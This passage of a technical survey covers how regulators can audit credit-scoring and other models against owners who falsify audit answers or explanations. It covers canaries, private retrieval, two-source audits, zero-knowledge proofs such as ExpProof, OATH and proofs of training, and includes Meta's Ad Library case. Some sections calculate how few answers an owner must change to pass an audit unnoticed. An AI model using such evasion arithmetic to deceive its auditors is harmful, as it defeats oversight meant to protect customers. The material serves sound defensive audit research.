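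Customers can rarely submit hundreds of altered applications, and a service may block anyone who tries. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool the answers they have already received. The number of pairs of answers to compare grows with the square of the number of users, so 1,000 users form about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million.

Most of those pairs are useless, because the two people differ in legitimate features too. If 20 independent yes-or-no features describe each applicant, and each answer is equally common, about one pair in a million will match on all 20. The 1,000 users would probably find at most one matching pair, and the 10,000 would find about 48. A matching pair would count as evidence only if the two people came from different groups and received different decisions.

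Explanations that state a definite rule are easier to contradict. If the lender says it refuses everyone with two missed payments, any accepted applicant with two missed payments disproves it, whatever else differs between the applicants. A statement that low income "counted most" doesn't imply what decision anyone else should get, so no other applicant's answer can contradict it. To make pooled answers useful, a regulator could therefore require lenders to state conditions that always lead to the same decision.

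Users who pool their explanations can expose a false explanation more easily than they can show that explanations are accurate in general. One contradiction disproves a definite rule, even if the users are not a random sample. Showing general accuracy would take a random sample as large as the locality bounds require. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a collective of users can never guarantee trust in a complex model with many features, and they call for auditors with more access. One advantage a collective has over a regulator that sends test applications is that its members hold decisions the lender actually made about customers.

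## Catching an owner who answers the audit differently

Every check described so far compares an explanation with the model's answers. These checks fail if the lender uses one model to make decisions about customers and another to answer the regulator. The explanations can then agree with every answer the regulator receives and still misdescribe how the lender treats its customers.

To answer an audit differently, the owner has to recognise audit queries, which is often easy. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note that auditors currently have to notify a platform before they audit it. In a poster on the same work, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that a platform can recognise auditors by the research interface they use, the internet addresses it has agreed not to block, or the pattern of their queries.

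### Meta's Ad Library

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's response (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

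Within a few months, the staff's searches found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the requirement. Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading. He said that Meta also removes them from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". In December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam advertisements (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). That view focuses on how Meta assessed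 and limited the risk, and Meta can still respond to it.

The deletions were real, so the library did not show regulators anything that users could not see. But the searches were no longer a fair sample, because Meta had cleaned up their results more thoroughly than the rest. A lender could similarly reconsider only the applications that a regulator was likely to ask about. It could go further by changing what it tells the regulator without changing how it treats customers.

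### How few answers have to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers an owner must alter to pass an audit of the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. Suppose the true gap on the audited cases is d, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group has n_min members in the audit. The owner must change at least

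(d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 applications with 200 from each group, one changed answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. To hide a gap of 0.01, which is one percentage point, the owner therefore has to change only two answers.

Hiding a gap takes fewer changed answers when the groups are unequal in size. The lender in the first section had a gap of 15 points. If the regulator tolerates 5, the lender must hide 10. That takes 20 changed answers if the 400 applicants are split equally between the groups, but only four if group b has 40 applicants.

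The auditor can try to catch the changes with canaries, queries to which it already knows the correct answer. For example, it could include applications that the lender has already decided for real customers. If the lender gives the regulator a different decision on one of them, the regulator has caught it. Suppose the owner changes m of n answers, the auditor has included k canaries, and q is the probability that the owner cannot recognise a given canary. The chance of detection is

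1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The table applies this formula to the audit of 400 applications, assuming that the owner cannot recognise any canary (q = 1).

| Answers changed | Gap hidden | Detection with 20 canaries | Detection with 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 9.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 10 points | 64% | 92% |
| 40 | 20 points | 88% | 99.5% |

Small gaps are therefore very hard to protect. To have a 95% chance of catching an owner who changes two answers, the auditor would need to know the correct answers to just over 310 of its 400 queries.

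Good canaries are also hard to find. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get the answers from the owner's public service or from crowdsourcing. Answers from the public service are better evidence, because a crowd worker may disagree with an honest model. But if the canaries are past customers, the lender may find them in its own files and answer those queries truthfully. An auditor can avoid this by submitting new applications under cover, as long as the lender does not notice the same application arriving twice.

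### Hiding the audited cases from the owner

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the owner answers far more queries than the audit uses and never learns which ones it used. The owner and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. The owner runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions in a table. It then sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic value that fixes the table's contents without revealing them. Finally, the auditor draws a random sample of the cases and retrieves only those decisions.

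The last step relies on private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. Suppose the table holds four decisions, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with every number encrypted, using a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. The owner multiplies each decision by the matching number and adds up the results:

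1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1

The owner sees only encrypted values, and only the auditor can decrypt the total. The auditor can also check the reply against the digest, so the owner cannot switch tables during the audit.

An owner who does not know the sample has to change answers across the whole candidate set. It must also allow for chance, since the sample may show a larger gap than the full set does. Let N_min be the size of the smaller group among the candidates. Godinot and colleagues prove that the owner can pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it makes

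(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

well-chosen changes, where d is now the gap on the full candidate set. The square root is the safety margin against an unlucky sample. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, and an owner willing to risk failure can make fewer.

To have a 95% chance of passing an audit of 200 applicants from each group, the lender needs a safety margin of 21 percentage points. It cannot achieve this if the regulator tolerates a gap of only 5 points, because even removing the whole gap would leave it 5 points below the limit. The table shows what the lender could do instead with 2,000 candidates, half from each group. The table assumes 20 canaries that the lender cannot recognise, and its chances of passing are approximate.

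| The lender's situation | Answers changed | Chance of meeting the limit | Chance that canaries expose it | Chance of passing unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 audited cases | 20 of 400 | 100% | 64% | 36% |
| Does not know them, reduces the gap to 5 points | 100 of 2,000 | 50% | 64% | 18% |
| Does not know them, removes the whole gap | 150 of 2,000 | 75% | 79% | 16% |

The protocol roughly halves the lender's chance of getting away with it by making the lender choose between a real risk of failing and a larger share of false answers. The larger number of changes contributes little, because a computer can change 100 answers as easily as 20, and a canary's chance of exposing the lender depends on the share of answers changed. An honest lender with no gap would still fail about one such audit in four by chance, so a regulator that tolerates only 5 points needs a larger sample.

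Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets covering credit card defaults, reoffending and hateful posts. They assumed an owner that wants to hide half of its gap and aims for an 80% chance of passing. The candidate set was always twice the size of the audit set. The table shows four of their seven settings, with 50 canaries.

| Dataset and attribute | Audited cases | Candidates | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, private retrieval | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, private retrieval |
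|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, gender | 6,750 | 13,500 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, gender | 1,389 | 2,778 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 1,389 | 2,778 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 18,225 | 36,450 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The gaps were measured on trained models, but the detection rates were calculated from the canary formula, and no deception was staged. Detection roughly doubles because the safety margin in all seven settings is larger than the gap the auditor tolerates, so the owner's best option is to hide the whole gap instead of half. Detection remained rare in the HateDay data because the original gap was below one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates.

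The retrieval itself takes little time or traffic. With a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no decisions, each query took about 1 millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic, so an audit of 400 cases would take less than half a second. With a table of 8 gibibytes, each query took 3.6 seconds. These times do not include the initial setup or running the owner's model on every candidate.

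The digest stops the owner from changing its answers during the audit, but not from filling the table with decisions that no customer would receive, which only the canaries test for. The candidates also have to resemble the owner's customers, or a fair result on them may be weak evidence that the service is fair. Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger alternative in which the owner runs a fixed model on encrypted cases, so it never sees the candidates. They consider this too slow and restrictive in practice, because the owner would have to do most of the model's calculations on encrypted numbers.

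### Comparing the audit with a second source

Canaries are a small second source of information about how the model treats customers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) base an entire audit on such a source. They first prove that an auditor with only the audit interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, because a dishonest owner can return exactly the answers a fair model would give.

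Their auditor therefore also collects decisions from a source the owner has not tailored to the audit, such as the website ordinary users see. For the lender, this could be decision letters that customers pass on to the regulator. The auditor then counts how often the two sources contradict each other.

The sources seldom match exactly. A recruitment firm's audit interface might ask for each applicant's gender, while its public form accepts only a résumé. The auditor could guess gender from first names, but a wrong guess can make an honest firm appear to contradict itself. Suppose the matching rule is right with probability p, and the owner has altered a share γ of the answers being compared. Each comparison then produces a contradiction with probability

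γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

With a rule that is right 94.2% of the time, an honest firm produces contradictions in 5.8% of comparisons, or about 7 out of 127. The auditor accuses the firm only if there are more than 12, which would happen to an honest firm in about 3% of audits. If the firm has altered a tenth of the answers, the auditor can expect about 19 contradictions and will catch the firm 94% of the time.

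The owner may not need to alter that many. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measure fairness by dividing one group's approval rate by the other's, and require a ratio of at least 0.8, a rule of thumb from US employment law. The lender approves 60% of group a and 45% of group b, a ratio of 0.75. To reach 0.8, it has to raise group b's reported rate to 48% by altering 3 in every 100 answers about that group. With 127 comparisons, all from group b, the auditor would catch this only about 28% of the time, and would need about 1,000 to catch it 95% of the time.

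This reasoning leads to the guarantee. The auditor works out the smallest lie that would let the owner pass the fairness test, then makes enough comparisons to detect a lie of that size. An owner who lies less fails the fairness test, and one who lies more is easier to catch. (The paper's formula for the smallest lie always gives a negative number, because it subtracts a value of at least 1 from the 0.8 threshold. The lender's figures above come directly from the approval rates.)

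Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model predicted this for women at 0.24 times the rate for men. The simulated owner hid the disparity by turning about 32% of the negative predictions for women into positive ones. The auditor caught the owner 70% of the time, using 127 comparisons out of 750 queries and a rule that guessed gender from French first names. Under the formula above, detection would be almost certain if the owner had altered 32% of all the answers compared. The owner altered only answers about women, which may explain part of the difference.

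Comparisons also take queries away from measuring fairness. In one split of the 750 queries, the auditor always caught the owner, but the margin of error on the fairness ratio grew to 57%.

The method works only if the owner cannot recognise the auditor in the second source, so the auditor may have to pose as an ordinary user. The auditor must also estimate the accuracy of its matching rule without the owner's help, for instance from a census. If the lender could persuade the regulator that the rule is wrong 8.5% of the time instead of 5.8%, the extra contradictions from altering 3% of its answers would look like ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an owner who influences this estimate can always hide its manipulation this way.

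A second source would not have exposed Meta's deletions, because Meta deleted the advertisements from the platforms as well as from the library. Hiding the searches from Meta would have been more useful, because it could not have cleaned up selected results without knowing which ones regulators would check.

### Using data the owner does not know about

An auditor who can't see the decisions customers receive may still be able to tell good decisions from bad ones. A regulator, for example, might have records of whether past borrowers repaid. If the lender changes its answers to look fair, some of the changed answers will probably be wrong, which will raise its error rate on these records. In their 2025 paper on prior knowledge, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who tests both whether the answers are fair and whether they contain too many errors to be believable.

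The owner must not know which records the auditor holds. If it does, it can look for a set of answers that is both fair and accurate enough to pass. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that such a set exists, because otherwise the auditor could conclude that the model was unfair without querying it. Under that assumption, an owner who knows the records can always pass, so the auditor can't use a public dataset to catch it.

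An owner who does not know the records can still change as few answers as possible. Developers have methods that make a model fairer while changing few of its decisions, and a dishonest owner can apply one of them only to the audit answers.

The harder the task, the more answers an owner can change without the auditor noticing. Suppose a lender's honest answers would include mistakes on 60 of the 400 applications (15%), and the regulator accepts up to 80 because credit decisions are hard to get right. The lender can then change 20 answers and hide a gap of 10 points, even if every change adds a mistake. If the honest answers had only 20 mistakes (5%) and the regulator accepted at most 24, the lender could add only 4 mistakes and hide a gap of 2 points.

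The theoretical guarantee also depends on this tolerance. It assumes that an honest model always falls within the tolerance and that all answer sets within it are equally likely. The auditor has no chance of detecting manipulation if its records show no gap, because making the answers fairer then also brings them closer to the correct ones. Detection is certain if the distance from the auditor's records to the nearest fair set of answers equals the tolerance. In between, the chance depends on the ratio of that distance to the tolerance and on the number of queries.

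In experiments with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups when the auditor did not check for errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the tolerance at the error rate of the best model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The gap an owner could hide fell to zero on one of four tasks, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. On the other three, owners could still hide part of the gap at every audit size.

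| Design | What the auditor needs | What the owner must not know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private retrieval | A large set of realistic cases and some canaries | Which cases the auditor reads, and which are canaries | The owner can alter answers across the whole set |
| Two-source audit | Customers' decisions and a matching rule of known accuracy | Who is collecting them | Small lies take many comparisons to detect |
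| Prior knowledge | Cases with correct answers | Which cases the auditor holds | The owner can hide changes among ordinary errors |

### Why flexible models are harder to audit

The owner might answer every audit query honestly and then switch models. Because the auditor can repeat its queries later, the new model must give the same answers to them to avoid detection, but it can treat everyone else differently. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) asked how far the demographic parity gap could move under these conditions if the auditor knows what type of model the owner uses.

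Some types of model make it hard for the owner to answer the audit differently. If the lender uses a formula with a fixed weight for each feature, every answer limits what the weights can be, and so limits the answers to other applications. A well-chosen query near the boundary between approval and refusal can rule out many formulas at once. But a very flexible model, such as a large collection of decision trees, may be able to fit any pattern of answers. Each answer then reveals nothing about other applications, and no query is more informative than another.

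For a type of model that can fit any pattern, the difference between the lowest and highest possible gaps after the audit is

2 − (share of group a queried + share of group b queried)

The full range is 2 because the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the regulator has queried 10% of each group, a range of 1.8 remains, because the lender could approve everyone else in group a and refuse everyone else in group b, or do the reverse. To limit the range to 0.05, or 5 percentage points, the regulator would have to query 97.5% of each group. The range depends only on the number of queries in each group, so no strategy can do better than picking applicants at random in the right proportions.

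The audit cannot rule this out, but a lender that approved people by group alone would lose money. Godinot and colleagues therefore tested how much accuracy an owner would give up by choosing a hard-to-audit kind of model. They compared 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets. The possible change in the gap increased with the models' capacity, measured by how well they could fit random labels. Choosing the hardest configuration to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, with exceptions for decision trees and linear models on a small dataset of 395 students.

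The configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so an honest owner would tend to choose one. A dishonest owner could choose a more flexible model without losing much accuracy or breaking any rule. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either certificates that the owner can't forge or more than black-box access.

### What it would take to protect explanations

These designs all protect predictions, and none of the papers extends them to explanations. The 2026 paper on private retrieval adapts its proof to another fairness measure and leaves outputs other than categories to future work. The 2024 paper on capacity suggests that faithful explanations would probably make audits more robust, but does not assume that the auditor has any. The 2025 paper on prior knowledge rejects explanations supplied by the owner as prior knowledge, because the owner knows their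 contents and can choose its answers to fit them.

Private retrieval could cover supplied explanations if the owner computed one for every candidate and stored it next to the decision. SHAP values for 20 features, at two bytes each, take 40 bytes, so a million applications would need about 40 megabytes, well within the table sizes that Godinot and colleagues timed. Computing the explanations could require many model queries, since a method such as LIME may use thousands for each one. The auditor would also need canaries with known explanations, for instance from letters to customers. The regulator would have to prescribe the method, settings and source of randomness, because otherwise an honest lender might give different explanations for the same decision.

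A two-source audit could compare the explanation a customer received with the one the lender gave the regulator for the same application. This would expose a lender that gave them different explanations, but not one that gave both the same false explanation, so the regulator would still have to test the explanations against the decisions. Audits that use prior knowledge are harder to adapt to explanations, because records can show whether a borrower repaid, but no comparable record shows the correct explanation for a refusal.

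Explanations that the auditor computes itself raise a different problem. LIME and the standard version of SHAP depend on the model's answers about artificial variants of an application. The auditor could add these variants to the candidate set and retrieve the answers privately, but it would have nothing to compare them with, because no customer has received a decision on an invented application and nobody knows whether an invented borrower would have repaid. Unless the auditor submits the variants under cover as real applications, the owner can alter the answers freely, as in the attacks on LIME and SHAP described earlier.

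Methods that work only from decisions on real cases, such as Rule of Thumb, avoid this problem. An auditor could retrieve the decisions privately, check some of them against customers' letters, and compute the explanations from the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

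## Proving that an explanation came from the deployed model

With canaries, an auditor can catch a dishonest lender only on the few applications whose correct answers the auditor already knows. The auditor could check any answer if the lender had to prove that the answer came from the model that decides real applications. The lender can prove this without revealing the model by using two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

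### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To commit to its model, the lender feeds the weights and a secret random number into a public function, then publishes the short value that comes out. The commitment is binding, meaning the lender cannot feasibly find different weights that match the published value. It is also hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the weights. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it a rival who suspected that the weights were 0.8, −1 and −5 could run them through the function and see whether the result matched.

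In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a public statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the lender is the prover, and the regulator or an applicant is the verifier. The statement might be that the lender knows weights that match the published commitment and give a certain application a score of 30. The lender computes the proof from the weights, and the verifier checks it with a much shorter calculation.

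Zero-knowledge proofs have three properties. Completeness means an honest lender can convince the verifier. Soundness means a lender has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

For a formula as simple as the lender's, one type of commitment does most of the work, because anyone can combine commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their weighted sum. Suppose the lender commits separately to its starting value of 30 and its three weights. The refused applicant from the first section earns 30, owes 14 and has missed two payments, so the regulator combines the four commitments into a commitment to

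30 + 30 × 0.8 + 14 × (−1) + 2 × (−5) = 30

The lender then opens only this combined commitment by revealing its random number. The regulator can confirm that the score is 30 without seeing the weights. Neural networks need more elaborate proofs because they do more than add and multiply by fixed weights.

Zero knowledge limits what the proof reveals, but the answers can still reveal the model. If the lender returns exact scores, a regulator can work out all four numbers in the formula from four well-chosen applications.

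### A proof for each explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these tools to explanations made with LIME. The model's architecture is public and its weights are secret. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes one commitment to the weights and another to a secret random number. LIME's settings are either public or fixed by a further commitment. The following steps then take place for each application:

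1. The applicant sends the lender the application and a random number.
2. The lender adds this number to its own secret one and uses the sum to generate the variants of the application that LIME needs.
3. The lender runs the committed model on the application and on every variant.
4. It fits LIME's linear model to the results and selects the features with the largest weights.
5. It returns the decision, the explanation and a single proof that it followed all these steps correctly.

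The applicant, or a regulator acting for them, checks the proof against the published commitments. The lender fixed its random number before seeing the applicant's, so it cannot choose a sum that produces convenient variants. It also cannot rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it likes, because the same sum always produces the same variants.

### Making LIME cheap enough to prove

Proving a calculation usually takes far more computing than doing it. Proof software also works with whole numbers, so the lender has to round its model's weights. Yadav and colleagues kept four decimal places, which reduced their neural networks' accuracy by about 1%.

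ExpProof then simplifies LIME. LIME uses an exponential function to weight the variants by their closeness to the original input, and proof software does not support that function directly. ExpProof either looks up the function's values in a table or gives all variants equal weight. It can also draw the variants uniformly instead of from a bell curve, which avoids the need for another table. Its main experiments used 300 variants, while Noppel gives LIME's default as roughly 2,000 queries.

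The linear fit called for a different solution. Software normally finds the best linear model through many small improvements, and proving each one would be expensive. ExpProof lets the lender find the fit outside the proof and then prove only that it is close to the best possible. The lender does this by supplying a lower bound on the error that any linear model could achieve. If w is the lender's fit, w* is the best fit, l measures error plus a penalty for complexity, and g is the lower bound, then

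l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g

The verifier doesn't need to know w*. For example, if the lender's fit has an l of 0.2504 and the lower bound on l is 0.2500, the fit's l is at most 0.0004 above the lowest possible value. The experiments allowed a difference of at most 0.001 between l and the bound.

When an applicant is far from the boundary between approval and refusal, the model may refuse every variant. A second version, BorderLIME, therefore moves away from the application in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME around the nearest point where it changed. Proving this takes longer because the proof must also cover the search.

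### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on one census dataset (14 features) and two credit datasets (20 and 23 features). They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. The table shows averages for the neural networks, run on a server with 64 processors, using bell-curve sampling and equal weights.

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
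|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

Proving the most computationally demanding version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes. To measure how faithful the explanations were, the researchers compared the linear model's predictions with the real model's on 1,000 points near each application. The simplified versions of standard LIME were about as faithful as the original, and BorderLIME was at least as faithful as standard LIME.

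These neural networks have fewer than 1,000 weights. The researchers also measured the main parts of the proof for deeper networks with 16 units per layer.

| Hidden layers | Sampling | Linear fit | Running the model | Model's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 s | 60 s | 42 s | 34% |
| 10 | 24 s | 60 s | 108 s | 56% |
| 20 | 25 s | 61 s | 179 s | 68% |
| 40 | 26 s | 62 s | 319 s | 78% |

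Sampling and fitting take almost the same time for every network, so for large models the total time depends on how fast the lender can prove a single run. *VeriLoRA* (2025) cites a system that proves a run of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights, in under 25 seconds. Yadav and colleagues cite a time of 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. An explanation with 300 variants requires 301 runs, including the original application. Proving them separately would take about two hours for GPT-2 and three days for the larger model.

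*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) has since applied its method to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model. It describes the proofs as computationally intensive but predicts that a version for graphics processors would be several orders of magnitude faster. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs, and put the cost for frontier models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. A lender with a small scoring model could therefore attach a proof to each explanation now, but one that uses a large language model could not do so at a reasonable cost.

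Proofs for other explanation methods are at an earlier stage. In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) built a system in which a neural network compares satellite photographs to decide whether a landowner has earned carbon credits. If the landowner disputes the result, the network's owner must supply a heat map and prove that it followed a prescribed method. The two networks tested had 463 and 23,365 weights. On a laptop, proving the separate steps of one explanation took about 3.5 minutes, and combining the proofs of the model runs into one that is quick to check took another 2.2 hours. Checking took about half a second. Instead of proving one step, the system publishes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the network's internal activity. The hash would reveal later changes to those values, but it does not by itself show that the network produced them.

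Nobody seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof for SHAP scores of input features. Exact SHAP scores require the model's average output for every combination of known features. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so for an arbitrary model the lender would have to prove a sampled approximation and also commit to the comparison group. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley scores for the records in a training set, not for input features. *XorSHAP* computes SHAP values for a collection of 60 decision trees in about 4.5 seconds per prediction, using secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. This protects secrecy, but without a commitment it would not show which model the lender had used.

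### What a valid proof rules out

A valid proof shows that the explanation was computed from the deployed model, which answers the first of the regulator's three questions. It does not show whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model is acceptable.

| What the lender might do | Does ExpProof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Explain decisions with a milder model | Yes, the same proof covers the decision and the explanation |
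| Use different models for the regulator and customers | Yes, if all of them check proofs against the same commitment |
| Make up an explanation | Yes |
| Change the method or repeat the sampling for one applicant | Yes |
| Choose convenient settings before committing to them | Only if the regulator prescribes the settings |
| Train a model to produce misleading explanations | No |

If the lender commits to rule B, it can prove that every explanation is genuine, but every explanation will attribute the decision to the branch (p) rather than group membership (z). Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that preventing such manipulation requires a proof about how the lender trained the model.

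The proof also doesn't make LIME more accurate. The lender can prove that it computed LIME's linear model correctly even if that linear model describes the real model badly.

Applicants can check only the inputs they know. If the lender adds an entry from a credit bureau to the form, the proof shows what the model did with that entry but not whether the entry is true. The bureau could solve this by digitally signing its records, so that the proof could also cover the signature.

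Godinot and colleagues point out that cryptographic audits also generally need the active cooperation of the model's owner, here the lender, and may be expensive to run. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand proofs, and customers would have to treat any answer without a proof as unverified.

### Certificates for a fixed dataset

A regulator may want proof of a property of the whole model, such as its accuracy or demographic parity gap. Usually, the owner commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it passes a test on an audit dataset. The auditor then certifies the commitment, and the owner proves to each customer that their answer came from the certified model.

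In 2025, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* showed that such a certificate may not hold on new data from the same distribution. One certified model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples. The cryptographic proof correctly shows how the model performs on the audit dataset, but the owner knew that dataset before finalizing the model.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), the full version of this work, examined nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the nine papers did not specify when the owner sees the audit data.

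Luck and colleagues propose a definition of security that concerns the whole distribution of cases instead of one dataset. It has four requirements:

- An owner whose model has the desired property should pass, except with a small probability.
- The owner should be unable to change the model after committing to it.
- The auditor should learn nothing about the model except that it has the property.
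- If the model lacks a slightly weaker version of the property on the distribution, the auditor should reject it with high probability, whatever the owner does.

Only the last requirement is new. It refers to a slightly weaker property because an auditor testing a finite sample cannot distinguish a model just inside the limit from one just outside it.

To meet this definition, the owner first commits to the model. The auditor then draws a fresh random sample of cases and sends it to the owner, who proves that the committed model passes the test on that sample. Because the owner commits before the sample is drawn, the sample is independent of the model, and the auditor can use ordinary statistics to estimate how far the result may differ from the model's performance on the whole distribution.

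Suppose the regulator wants the lender's model to be wrong about at most a share t of borrowers. It draws n cases and accepts the model if the error on them is at most t + δ. If the regulator accepts, it can be confident that the true error is at most t + 2δ. The chance of wrongly rejecting a model that meets the limit t, or of accepting one with an error above t + 2δ, is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases, a limit of 15% and a δ of 2 percentage points, the regulator accepts a model that is wrong about up to 17% of the sample. The formula gives 2e^(−8), about 0.0007, so a model with a true error above 19% would pass less than once in 1,000 audits. Halving δ to 1 point requires 40,000 cases. The regulator needs a new sample for each audit because the lender has seen the old one. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public dataset or reuses one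 that the owner has largely seen.

ExpProof follows the same order for individual explanations, since the lender commits to its weights before it receives an application. A regulator could extend this to certify explanations in general, for example that LIME's linear models match the real model well on most fresh applications. Nobody seems to have built such a certificate. At 1.17 minutes each, proving explanations for 10,000 applications would take about eight days on one server, and proving how well they match the model would take more time.

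### Certificates based on customers' decisions

A certificate issued before deployment can become outdated if the lender's customers change. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents OATH, a system that instead certifies fairness on the cases the owner receives in deployment. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes an earlier version in detail.

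In the 2024 version, the lender commits to its model and proves that the demographic parity gap is small on a dataset it may choose itself. It then answers customers without a proof for each answer. Each customer sends the regulator a hash of their application and the decision, which fixes both without revealing them. The lender and the customer exchange digital signatures, so if a record later fails a check, the regulator can tell which of them changed it.

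At the audit, the lender proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit. The regulator then picks a random sample of ν records from each group. For each one, the lender must prove that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash. If the gap the lender reports differs by ε from the one an honest lender would have reported, the chance of catching it is at least

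1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The table shows what this means when the regulator checks 3,800 records from each group.

| Difference between the honest and reported gaps | Largest chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 5 in a billion |
| 0.5 points | 0.007% |
| 0.25 points | 0.9% |

Every record can serve as a canary here, because the regulator no longer needs to know the correct answer in advance. About 600 records per group are enough for a 95% chance of catching a 1-point difference, regardless of how many customers the lender has.

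On a laptop, each customer's answer took about a quarter of a second and the audit of 7,600 records took about 83 minutes. These figures are for logistic regression, a simple model similar to the lender's formula. Large networks take much longer. Franzese and colleagues estimate that proving one answer from one image network with tens of millions of weights takes about nine minutes, so proving 7,600 would take one machine about 48 days.

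*FairZK* (2025) proves fairness from the committed model. In its comparisons, it was 96 to 161 times faster than OATH, but it does not check the decisions customers received.

OATH's guarantee holds only if the lender, the regulator and the customers do not collude, and the lender cannot invent customers. It covers only decisions the lender has already made. Luck and colleagues list OATH among the methods that resist the fixed-dataset problem, but note that it requires continuous checking and gives no formal guarantee about future cases.

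OATH and ExpProof check different things. A lender whose model produces misleading explanations can pass ExpProof, but those explanations don't affect whether OATH finds a demographic parity gap, because OATH counts decisions. OATH cannot show a refused applicant which features mattered, or whether the lender's reasons for the gap are legitimate. A lender could use one commitment for both, so the regulator would know that the explanations and the fairness certificate concern the same model.

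## Proving how the model was trained

A lender can prove that its explanations are genuine even if it tuned the committed model to make them misleading. To rule out such tuning, the regulator needs to know how the lender produced the committed weights. The lender could hand over its data, code and random seed and let the regulator repeat the training, but that would reveal everything the lender wants to keep secret. The lender can instead use a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that the committed weights result from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the weights or the data.

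Such a proof rules out the most direct manipulation. An owner that rewards certain explanations during training, or adjusts the weights afterwards, cannot prove that it followed a procedure without those steps. The regulator must be able to read the procedure, because otherwise the lender could write the reward into it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the procedure, which is often a trade secret.

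### A proof for every training step

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a protocol called ZkAudit. The lender would use it as follows:

1. It publishes a separate commitment to each training record, in sorted order.
2. It uses a public source of random numbers to set the order in which training goes through the records.
3. It trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves each step.
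4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

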